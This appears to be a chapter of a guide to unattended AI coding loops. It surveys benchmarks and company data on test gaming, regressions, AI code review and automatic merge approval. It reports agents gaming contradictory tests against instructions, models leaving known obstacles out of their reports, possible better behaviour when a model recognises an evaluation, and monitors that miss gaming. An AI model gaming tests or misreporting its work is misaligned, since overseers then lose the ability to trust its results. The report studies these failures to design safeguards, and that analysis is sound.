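*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures test gaming by changing the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written request. For instance, if the correct answer is 2, the changed test might expect 3. Agents are told to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that does this fails the test, so any pass means that the agent gamed it.

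Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each of 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles. In one version, a single expected answer was wrong. In the other, the tests contradicted each other, for example by expecting both 2 and 3 for the same input. The researchers removed SWE-bench problems whose changed tests passed with the original correct solution or with no solution.

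GPT-5, then one of the leading models, gamed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one wrong answer and 54% of those with a contradiction. It gamed only 2.9% of the short puzzles with one wrong answer. These rates are for 2025 models and shouldn't be used to describe current ones, but the comparisons between conditions will probably stay valid for longer.

GPT-5 gamed over 85% of the short contradictory puzzles when told little more than to implement the function and not modify the tests, but only 1% when given the strict instruction to stop and explain. On the longer SWE-bench problems, stricter wording lowered its gaming rate only from 66% to 54%. A written instruction is worth having, but it helped least on the tasks closest to a programmer's work.

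Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person helped more. With this option, GPT-5's gaming rate on the contradictory SWE-bench problems fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. This supports letting an agent leave its pull request open and propose a change to the gate. Letting agents try again after a failure raised the average share of ordinary problems solved from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the gaming rate from 33% to 38%. A team should therefore probably limit attempts in a loop and send the remaining failures to a person.

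Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' access to the tests. In the main experiment, agents could both read and edit them. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, but this is almost guaranteed, because an agent can hardly satisfy a wrong test it has never seen. Agents also solved fewer of the ordinary problems when the tests were hidden. This drop may partly reflect tests that require details missing from the request, which OpenAI found in its audit of the same benchmark. Making the tests read-only reduced gaming but did not end it, and avoided the drop in ordinary performance.

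Read-only access thus protects against an agent altering a test, and a holdout check protects against it fitting its code to the test. The online shop's set-up uses both, although Zhong and colleagues didn't try them together.

Model-based checks are a less certain protection. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read records of the agents' work to look for gaming. These monitors caught 86 to 89% of cases on the short puzzles but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench problems. Park and Choi cite a more favourable result from *EvilGenie* (Gabor and colleagues, 2025), where a judge model was highly effective at spotting gaming in code and hidden tests added little. A monitor probably works best when the change is short and the gaming is obvious from reading it.

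### Test gaming by current models

AI companies report some results of this kind in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of the problems when it wasn't warned against doing so and 20.0% when it was. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0% without a warning and 37.5% with one. Anthropic used different problems from *ImpossibleBench*, so these figures can't extend the 2025 series, but they show that gaming remained common in a leading model in 2026.

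Newer models differ widely in how often they reward hack. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the results of tests by the security company Gray Swan in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, was at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. The rates are for reward hacking in general, so they may not match how often these models game a programming test. Even so, a team that switches models to save money may change this risk far more than it expects.

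An agent with a low gaming rate may still not report its work fully. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card, which states that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. His review *Claude Opus 4.8*, by contrast, notes that Anthropic's model had become more honest, especially in agent work. For an unattended loop, the safe course is to ignore the agent's own summary when deciding whether to merge.

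### From contrived tasks to ordinary work

A gaming rate on impossible problems measures how often an agent games the tests when honest work can't pass them. Most requests in a real project can be completed honestly. If 2% of a team's requests come with a test that contradicts them, and the agent games half of those, gaming affects 1% of changes. The true figure could be higher because agents sometimes game tests that they could have passed honestly. Zhong and colleagues manually checked some of the runs that their monitors had flagged on ordinary, solvable problems, and most of them involved gaming.

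The contrived tasks may also exaggerate the problem. When a test and a request disagree in a real repository, the test is sometimes right, because someone updated it but not the description. A reasonable programmer might also follow the test in that case. Zhong and colleagues told their agents which to follow, but people making real requests rarely do.

A model may also recognise an artificial test and behave better than usual. According to OpenAI's card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Some of the improvement in measured rates could therefore disappear in ordinary work, though nobody knows how much.

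More realistic evidence is starting to appear. An Alignment Forum post, *why do models task game*, mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro and draws several of its key results from a long, realistic coding task. The post also reports that, across many models, those that game tasks more tend to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. It leaves open whether these models intend to deceive or have a cruder habit of producing something that looks right.

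Park and Choi also describe a real consumer website that an agent loop ran for about six weeks. The loop approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. This is one anonymous case without a comparison group, but the site was real, so there was no artificial test for the loop to recognise.

A team can also measure its own agents by occasionally slipping in a request that conflicts with its test, on a branch that can't merge, and counting how often the agent reports the conflict. Even if an agent reported all 50 conflicts in a trial, the 95% upper bound on its gaming rate would be about 7%, by the formula used earlier for gates. The requests would have to look like the team's normal work, and the team would need to repeat the trial whenever it changed the model.

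## Experiments on long chains of changes that nobody checks

Most of the experiments so far ended when the agent finished its task. In an unattended loop, the next task starts from whatever the agent left behind, so an unnoticed mistake can also spoil later work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how often this happens when nobody checks the agent's work. Both work at Amazon. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, gives an agent 20 requests in a row on the same code.

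### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta took the requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They looked for changes that developers had made to code and tests together, and kept those whose new tests failed on the old code and passed on the new. A language model then wrote a specification from the tests without access to the developers' code. The benchmark has 280 chains of twenty consecutive requests each. In every chain, the developers' own code passes all the hidden tests at every step.

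The agent gets one specification at a time, in a fresh conversation, so its only record of earlier work is the repository. It edits the code, runs whatever tests it likes and submits. A separate machine then runs the hidden tests for that specification and all earlier ones. A submission that fails the tests for its own specification counts as a silent miss, and one that breaks a previously passing test counts as a regression. The agent isn't told the results and moves on to the next specification.

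Ten models made eight attempts at each chain. On average, 51% of attempts ended with code that passed every test in the chain, and about 39% did so with no misses or regressions along the way.

| Model | All tests pass at the end | No miss or regression at any step | At least one regression | Requests complete when submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
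| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

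The last column looks low compared with another result from Cuadron and Gupta, who report that agents complete about 95% of single requests when the code they start from is sound. The difference arises mostly because a request within a chain counts as complete only if the tests still failing from earlier requests pass too. If an agent gets request 6 wrong, never repairs it, and does requests 7 to 10 correctly, all five count as incomplete. Across the ten models, 73% of requests ended with every test passing, 18% added no new fault but left an old one in place, and about 9% added a new fault.

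### How a small failure rate adds up

In chains that had been flawless so far, the models failed 3 to 6% of requests. The average over the ten models is about 4.6%, and the rate did not fall as the chains went on. If every request has the same independent 4.6% chance of failing, the chance of getting through 20 requests without a failure is

(1 − 0.046)^20 = 0.954^20 ≈ 0.39

which is the 39% that Cuadron and Gupta measured. Opus 5.5 failed about 2.8% of requests, and 0.972^20 is about 57%, close to its measured 56%. At the average rate, a flawless run becomes less likely than not by the fifteenth request. For 90% of chains to finish without a failure, the rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

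Agents can repair their mistakes later in a chain, which is why 51% of attempts still finished with every test passing. But depending on the model, only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed ever passed again, usually within a request or two.

Switching models would probably not help much. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request in 45% of cases, compared with about 5% if the positions were unrelated. Some requests are harder than others, and some may have faulty tests, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench. A judge model examined all 4,787 failures from the first attempts, and a second model reran the doubtful ones. The second model attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%) to tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. If faulty tests also caused 17% of the first failures in each chain, the failure rate would be about 3.8%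 and the share of flawless chains about 46%.

That correction is rough because models made the judgments and people have not yet reviewed the specifications. For 96% of the failed requests, at least one other attempt or model had passed from a correct starting point, so few of the tests were impossible. Even 46% would be a poor result for a loop that runs overnight.

### Why the agents don't notice

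The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but this barely helped. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% contained a new failure, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. The tests probably reflected the same misreadings of the request as the code.

In about 44% of first failures, the agent broke something that had worked before. Most of these cases involved behavior that an earlier request in the same chain had asked for, typically about three requests back. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol was working on cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. Request 8 had asked for decorators, labels that a programmer writes above a function, and two of them had to register a command even when used alone. Request 9 asked for the decorators to work together on one function. The agent saw that the previous commit had only just added the decorators and concluded, "There was no earlier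 decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote the two decorators so that neither registered a command alone. The new feature worked and the visible tests passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain.

In most real projects, the tests for request 8 would have stayed in the repository, and the agent or the server would have run them. BOBA-Bench hides such tests, so its results apply best to a loop with few outside checks, such as Huntley's Ralph. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests from earlier requests in the repository, and the success rate on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with reliable data.

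Keeping the old tests as gates should help further. In 38.5% of first failures, every test for the new request passed and only earlier behaviour broke, so a gate that tested just the new feature would have accepted the change. Regressions were also common in *SWE-CI* (2026), another benchmark of long-term maintenance. Most models avoided all regressions in fewer than a quarter of its runs, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half.

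### Whether agent-written code is a worse base

The failures may occur because agents write code that is hard to build on. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by giving agents the same request on two versions of a project, one in which developers had written the earlier changes and one in which the agent had written them, retrying each change until it passed its hidden tests. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged about 1 percentage point lower on the agent's code than on the developers' code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The drop was statistically clear for three models. The comparison excludes any stage of a project that an agent could not reach with correct code, so it probably underrepresents the hardest projects.

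The next request failed much more often when it built on code with a silent miss. The table gives the share of next requests that failed their own tests, excluding failures inherited from the miss.

| Model | After a correct change | After a silent miss | Same requests as after the miss, from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
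| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Comparing the first two columns exaggerates the effect for Fable 5 and Astra, because the requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. After the last column corrects for this, the difference is about 9 points for Fable 5 (which could be chance), 15 for Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The failure rate rose further as unrepaired mistakes accumulated, although those requests also came later in chains that were already going badly.

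In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different benchmark. They built 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects and ran each later task twice, once on the developers' earlier changes and once on the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on their own code than on the developers'. The gap disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the new task. Agents then did 2.7 points better on their own code, though that difference could be chance.

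One example shows how a mistake spreads. An agent working on a library that reads lists of file changes split the input into lines incorrectly. On the next task, it reused its faulty code and failed, but it solved the same task when it started from the developers' version.

This is fairly good news for a team that wants to stop reading code. Agent-written code does not seem to need special treatment once it has passed thorough tests, although it is hard to have tests that catch the agent's mistakes.

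### Whether a second model can catch the misses

A team without such tests might ask another model to review each change. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of their ten models 1,090 wrong implementations from the chains. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers weren't told which model had written the code. They could write and run tests, and had up to 60 model calls for each review.

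On average, the models were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The four Claude models, both GLM models and Kimi K3 were lenient and accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict, but they still accepted 40 to 55% of the wrong implementations, and they rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, but it accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of pairs.

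Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 90 are wrong. With Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, about 69 wrong changes and 839 correct ones would get through, so 7.6% of the accepted changes would be wrong, compared with 9% without review. With GPT-6 Astra, about 36 wrong changes and 379 correct ones would get through, so 8.8% would be wrong. Astra would reject more than half of the correct changes along with more than half of the wrong ones.

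A reviewer from a different company was stricter but not clearly more accurate. The GPT models accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37 to 52% of other models', but they also rejected far more of the other models' correct work. They seem to have favoured code like their own whether or not it was correct, which is a different problem from the shared gaps in knowledge that Zietsman looked for.

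These reviews were harder than ordinary code review. Every wrong implementation came from an agent that had already judged it complete, and some may have been counted as wrong only because a hidden test was too strict. This difficulty may partly explain why GitHub's own estimates for Copilot's reviews are so much higher. But the reviewer in an unattended loop has to catch the mistakes that the author missed, and the models were barely better than chance at doing so.

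### What one message from outside recovers

Cuadron and Gupta next tried telling the agents when they had failed. If any of the chain's hidden tests failed after a request, the agent received a message that outside verification had failed, without details, and got one chance to fix the problem before the next request. It did so in a fresh conversation that contained the original specification and the message.

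Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain was 22 points for GLM-5.3 but 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for three of the ten models it could be due to chance. In a related experiment with five models, the next request failed 3 to 12% of the time after a successful repair, about as often as after a correct change, but 23 to 31% of the time after a failed repair. Part of this difference may come from selection rather than the repair itself, because the mistakes that agents can repair are probably milder.

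Naming the failing tests helped more than repeating the bare message. These are the shares of misses repaired by the two models with complete results:

| Model | One bare message | Up to four bare messages | One message that names the failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 28.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.6% | 14.4% | 37.1% |

Repeating a bare message worked better when the agent still had the conversation in which it had made the mistake. In that case, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 needed three or four bare messages to do as well as they did with one message that named the tests.

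When a holdout check reports only a pass or a fail, the agent therefore misses some repairs it would otherwise make. A team could reduce this loss by telling the agent which cases failed in one part of the hidden set and keeping the rest secret for the final decision.

The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points for every model, although the rise was statistically clear for only four. An agent that starts a repair in a fresh conversation has to work out what the code does before it can fix it. When the message named the tests, about 12% of repairs broke a test that had been passing, compared with 5 to 7% after a bare message. A repair should therefore go through every gate again, including those the original change passed.

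Rare false alarms did little harm. Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected some correct submissions from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points compared with perfect verdicts, but rejecting one in two removed most of the benefit. The agents kept their conversations in this experiment, and about 98% of the needless repairs left the code working.

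Needless repairs were riskier in fresh conversations. Across the five models with available results, 3.5 to 11.4% of these repairs broke a passing test when one in ten correct submissions was rejected. When half of Opus 5.5's correct submissions were rejected, its completion rate fell from 76% to 67%, slightly below the 69% it reached with no verdicts. A gate that often rejects good work could therefore leave a team no better off than it would be without one.

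The hidden tests were correct by the benchmark's own standard, and a real team's gates won't always be. But BOBA-Bench moved on to the next request even when a repair failed. A required check on the repository server would have kept the faulty change out of the main branch, so later requests could have started from sound code. The 59% therefore doesn't predict the results of a well-gated loop, which might complete fewer requests but should carry fewer mistakes into later ones.

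Cuadron and Gupta list several other limits. The projects are all in Python and many are small, with a median of about 1,200 lines of code at the start of a chain. The requests in a chain don't all depend on each other. Nearly all the code dates from before the models' training ended, and three Claude models could reproduce 14 to 19% of sampled passages almost word for word, although they did not clearly do better on the projects they had memorised. The tests check only whether the code behaves correctly, not whether it is readable.

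### Whether the structure decays

Agents may leave code that works but gets harder to change each time. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests for this decay with 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps. An agent builds a program from scratch, then extends it as the specification grows. For instance, a code search tool first handles only Python, then more languages, then searches by structure. The specifications describe what the program must do but not how to organise it, and the tests are hidden from the agent.

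Their main measure of decay, which they call structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total function weight that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, so each weighs 4 × √16 = 16. It also has one large function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which weighs 200. Erosion is 200 / (160 + 200), or 56%. If an agent adds the next feature to the large function, bringing it to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, the function's weight rises to 360 and erosion rises to 69%.

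The agents often did this. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and the share of code that was duplicated or needlessly wordy rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program written by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects and found average erosion of 34%, against 68% in the agents' programs. Erosion also rose over time in a smaller share of the projects (53%) than of the agents' programs. The comparison is not quite fair, because each step in the benchmark adds a feature to a young program, while a commit in an established project may change a few lines. Some of the faster erosion per step is therefore to be expected. The higher level of erosion is harder to explain this way, especially since small open-source hobby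 projects had about the same level as large ones.

In *SlopCodeBench*, the best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of steps, and no model got through a whole problem. The paper therefore can't show on its own that structure decays while the tests pass. The cost of each step more than doubled from start to finish, but this could simply be because the programs had grown.

The other two benchmarks suggest that decay has little effect on the next change if the tests pass, at least over short periods. Pan and colleagues found no penalty, but their sequences have only three tasks and the typical change is 17 lines. Cuadron and Gupta compared agent-written and developer-written code after 14 verified requests. For the five models they studied first, success on the agents' code ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.8 points higher than on the developers' code, with wide margins of error.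 Neither experiment lasted long enough to rule out a slow decline, and neither measured how well a person could understand the resulting code.

Telling agents to write cleaner code made their code cleaner at first but usually didn't stop it from decaying. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Orlanski and colleagues tried this with three models, and only GPT 5.4 finished with cleaner code than it started with. A ratchet on complexity might do better than a prompt because it would apply at every step, but they did not test one.

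## What company data and surveys show about automatic approval

The benchmarks leave out protections that many companies have, such as staged releases and engineers who watch for errors afterwards. Some companies now let software approve part of their changes, and several have published results from real products. But none reports randomly assigning changes to software or a human reviewer, and most of the figures come from the company that built the system.

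### How Meta picks changes that need no reader

Meta's account is the most detailed. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Meta built because its reviewers were falling behind. Over a year, the number of lines of code per change merged by people rose 106%, and developers submitted 51% more changes a month. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

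RADAR treats a change differently depending on who or what wrote it. When a fixed script makes the same edit in many files, people vet the script once, and RADAR then approves whatever it produces. If a language model writes the edits, RADAR checks each one. Meta's RACER agent works from preset prompts called runbooks, each for one kind of job, such as removing dead code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no production incidents in 60 days and people have rarely rejected them or undone them after they were merged. Meta excludes runbooks with "test" in their names so that agents don't alter the test infrastructure unsupervised.

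A change from RACER then has to pass three layers:

- Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code under financial-reporting controls.
- A machine-learned risk score estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Runbooks with a good record can merge changes from the safest 50%, and most other automated sources only from the safest 20%.
- A language model reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and place every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting or added logging. Any sign of a bug or security problem sends the change to a person.

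Approved changes wait for a set period, during which a person can reject them. RADAR can also approve changes that people write, but by default only those in the safest 5% are eligible. The author can merge such a change immediately and have a colleague read it later. If the change passes stricter checks, nobody has to read it.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes it merged had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. RADAR handles only changes that Meta already expects to be safe, which makes these ratios less impressive.

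The risk score itself shows how much this selection could matter. As an example of its accuracy, Adams and colleagues say that flagging the riskiest 10% of changes might catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose people reviewed every change in the same way. The flagged tenth would still cause 60% of the incidents and the other nine tenths only 40%, so the incident rate among the flagged changes would be

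(60 / 10) ÷ (40 / 90) = 13.5

times the rate among the rest. RADAR's changes could therefore look much safer than the others even if its own review caught nothing.

The paper doesn't give the underlying rates, and the denominators are unclear. It reports both ratios for the changes RADAR reviewed, a larger group than the changes RADAR merged. If all the reverts came from changes RADAR merged, and the comparison group contains only merged changes, RADAR's revert rate would be about 54% of the other rate instead of 33%. The paper also claims RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this may mean changes with human reviewers took three or four times as long.

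Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. But they give only one revert ratio and one incident ratio for all 535,290 changes, so readers can't compare the periods before and after. According to a footnote, experts examined every incident. The wording is ambiguous, but they seem to have judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That judgment is better evidence for RADAR than the ratios, although the experts made it in hindsight.

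### GreenLight and Claude Ship

PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, has adopted a similar system. In its May playbook for AI coding, PyTorch (2026) announced plans to build an open-source version of RADAR. It also said it would consider merging code that nobody had reviewed if a person had reviewed the program that verifies the code, though it had no precedent for this. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the resulting system, GreenLight, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers. Limiting it to maintainers seems wise, since a stranger could submit code with instructions meant to fool the reviewer.

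On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Ship, which offers automatic approval to other companies. It includes Claude Approvals and two tools that cannot approve changes: Code Review, which looks for problems in a pull request, and PR Steward, which fixes failed checks and responds to reviewers' comments.

The policy can sort changes by risk. Spargo, in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, describes the tiers that Anthropic uses internally. Documentation may need no human approval once the automated checks pass, an ordinary product change may need one reviewer, and a change in the highest tier may need two. For the online shop, a policy along these lines might read:

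```text
Help pages: approve if every required check passes.
Ordinary product code: one human reviewer.
Refunds, logins and this policy file: two human reviewers.
```

The last line includes the policy file because an agent that could change it without a reader could move refunds into the lowest tier.

Teams also have to decide who counts as a reviewer. According to Spargo, the policy can specify whether the developer who created a change counts towards the required human approvals. If that developer only prompted an agent and then approved the result, one approval might mean that nobody else reviewed it. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, part of a training course, warns that GitHub can count a bot's approving review towards the required number, so a team that wants separation of duties should require approval from a code owner.

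Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, in which Claude Approvals reports what it would decide but doesn't approve anything. This mode builds confidence, and because people still read every change, it also lets the team measure how often they find a real fault in a change the software would have approved. The team can then use that share in the reading rule without doing extra reviews. People and the software disagree on few enough changes that the team can examine each one.

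### More merges and a lower revert rate

Anthropic reported that the number of pull requests merged by the team that builds Claude Code more than doubled between June and September, and the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes both results from the launch post.

The number of reverts probably still rose. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and later reverted 50 of them, or 5%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3% of those, which is 60. The number of reverts is then

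2 × 0.6 = 1.2

times what it was, an increase of 20%. Both of Anthropic's figures are "more than", so the true increase could be larger or smaller. With twice as many merges, the share would have to fall by half just to keep the number of reverts level.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. The share, which improved a lot, is the better measure for a manager who wants to know how reliable each change is. The number is closer to what matters to customers, who care more about how often the product breaks, although they also got twice as many changes.

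The figures are weak evidence about automatic approval itself. They cover all of the team's pull requests, including the sensitive ones that people still read, and Anthropic describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process. Better models or smaller pull requests could also have lowered the revert share. If Anthropic counted all the reverts on one date, the September changes would have had three months less to go wrong, which could also have lowered the share. The Tech Portal notes that nobody has independently checked the figures and that Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security holes.

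### Results from three smaller companies

Vercel, a web hosting company, published a clearer count in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026). The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week for the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. An agent reviews and merges 58% of them, or at least 230 a week, without human review. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

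Before Vercel made the switch, people had approved over half of the pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. Phamous and colleagues took this as a sign that most reviews weren't catching anything. But if 96% of changes are sound, even a careful reviewer will find no fault in 96% of them. Approval in under five minutes is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping, though five minutes may be plenty for a change to one line of documentation. Settling the question would require knowing how many faults the other reviews caught.

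At the customer-service software company Intercom, agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in the two main codebases, but software approves only a little over 19% without a human reviewer, according to the company's *AI is approving our pull requests*. Merged code reaches users in 12 minutes on average, and Intercom argues that small, frequent releases make a fault easier to find and undo. If so, the same approval policy would be riskier at a company that releases once a month.

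At Customer.io, a marketing software company, the median or average wait (the summary doesn't specify which) fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, also reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests. By the formula used earlier for gates, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/500) ≈ 0.74%

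or about 1 in 136. Incidents are rare in any case. If the true rate were 1 in 500, a team would still have a 37% chance of seeing none in 500 changes (0.998^500). The result rules out a disaster but can't show whether software approves changes as safely as people do.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

The best independent evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company supplied its records but took no part in the analysis. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

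Output per developer had almost doubled by April 2026, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. Pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its level then. The table shows how review changed. Its counts are calculated from the reported shares, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025, and are approximate because the shares may start from a slightly different date.

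| Pull requests with | Share at first | Share by April 2026 | Count at first | Count by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People did more reviewing than before and commented on more pull requests, but the amount of new code grew faster. The number of pull requests that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. The company began to approve changes automatically only late in the period, so a good deal of this happened without anyone deciding that people should read less.

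The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, so there was no visible collapse in quality. But the number of reverts rose, as in the Anthropic example. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, reverts per developer were 1.4 times as high as without AI, and all pull requests per developer were 1.8 times as high.

Bug fixes grew faster than either, to 2.6 times their earlier level. Developers may have been using their extra capacity to clear old bugs, or the new code may have had more of them. He and colleagues couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's bug tracker. They found that developers who made AI-labelled changes were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. That comparison doesn't count fixes by colleagues or faults that surface later.

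Among the changes that people did review, AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when AI had written the code. Both results suggest that reviewing an agent's code takes somewhat more effort per change than reviewing a colleague's, and there is also more of it to review.

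He and colleagues call the company a near-best case because it set no limit on AI spending and had many new repositories. The revert results may also make AI look better than it is, since developers may have given it the safer changes.

### What a revert rate leaves out

A fault adds to the revert rate only if somebody notices it and the team then undoes the change. Leaving aside precautionary reverts,

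revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults undone

Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, and the team notices half of them, reverts 30% of those it notices, and patches the rest. The revert rate is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.6%. If the team then stops reading the code, understands it less well, and notices only 35% of the faulty changes, the revert rate falls to 0.42%. This is an apparent improvement of 30%, even though 4% of changes are still faulty.

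Coding agents may also lower the share of faults that end in a revert, because a team has less reason to undo a whole change when an agent can write a repair in minutes. The revert rate doesn't count those repairs. Production incidents are a better measure of serious harm, but they miss slow decay of the codebase, wrong amounts that no customer questions, and security holes that nobody has exploited yet.

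The merge rate is even less informative. It stayed level in He and colleagues' study, but a worse gate can raise it by approving changes too leniently. Time to merge measures a real benefit to developers, but not whether the approval was right.

A company could avoid the selection problem by randomly choosing half of the changes its policy would approve, sending them to a human reader, and comparing what happened afterwards in the two groups. Random assignment would make the groups equally easy. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 1% to 1.5%, the company would need about 7,700 changes in each group. At Vercel's rate of 230 a week, that would take more than a year. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day and approves about 60%, so it could supply enough changes in about a day, though the reverts would take longer to appear. Smaller companies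 would learn more from recording the faults that readers find in observe-only mode.

### Who reads agents' code in open-source projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a mark of popularity). They found no recorded review for 61% of them. Among the rest, AI alone had reviewed 59%, people alone 10%, and both 31%, so people had reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests.

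The low overall review rate doesn't necessarily mean that unattended merging is widespread. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, at least one person had reviewed 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's (calculated from the published counts). Projects with little review seem to account for most of the low overall rate. A missing review record also doesn't prove that nobody read the change. A developer working alone may read the agent's code and merge it without leaving a comment, and some of the pull requests may never have been merged.

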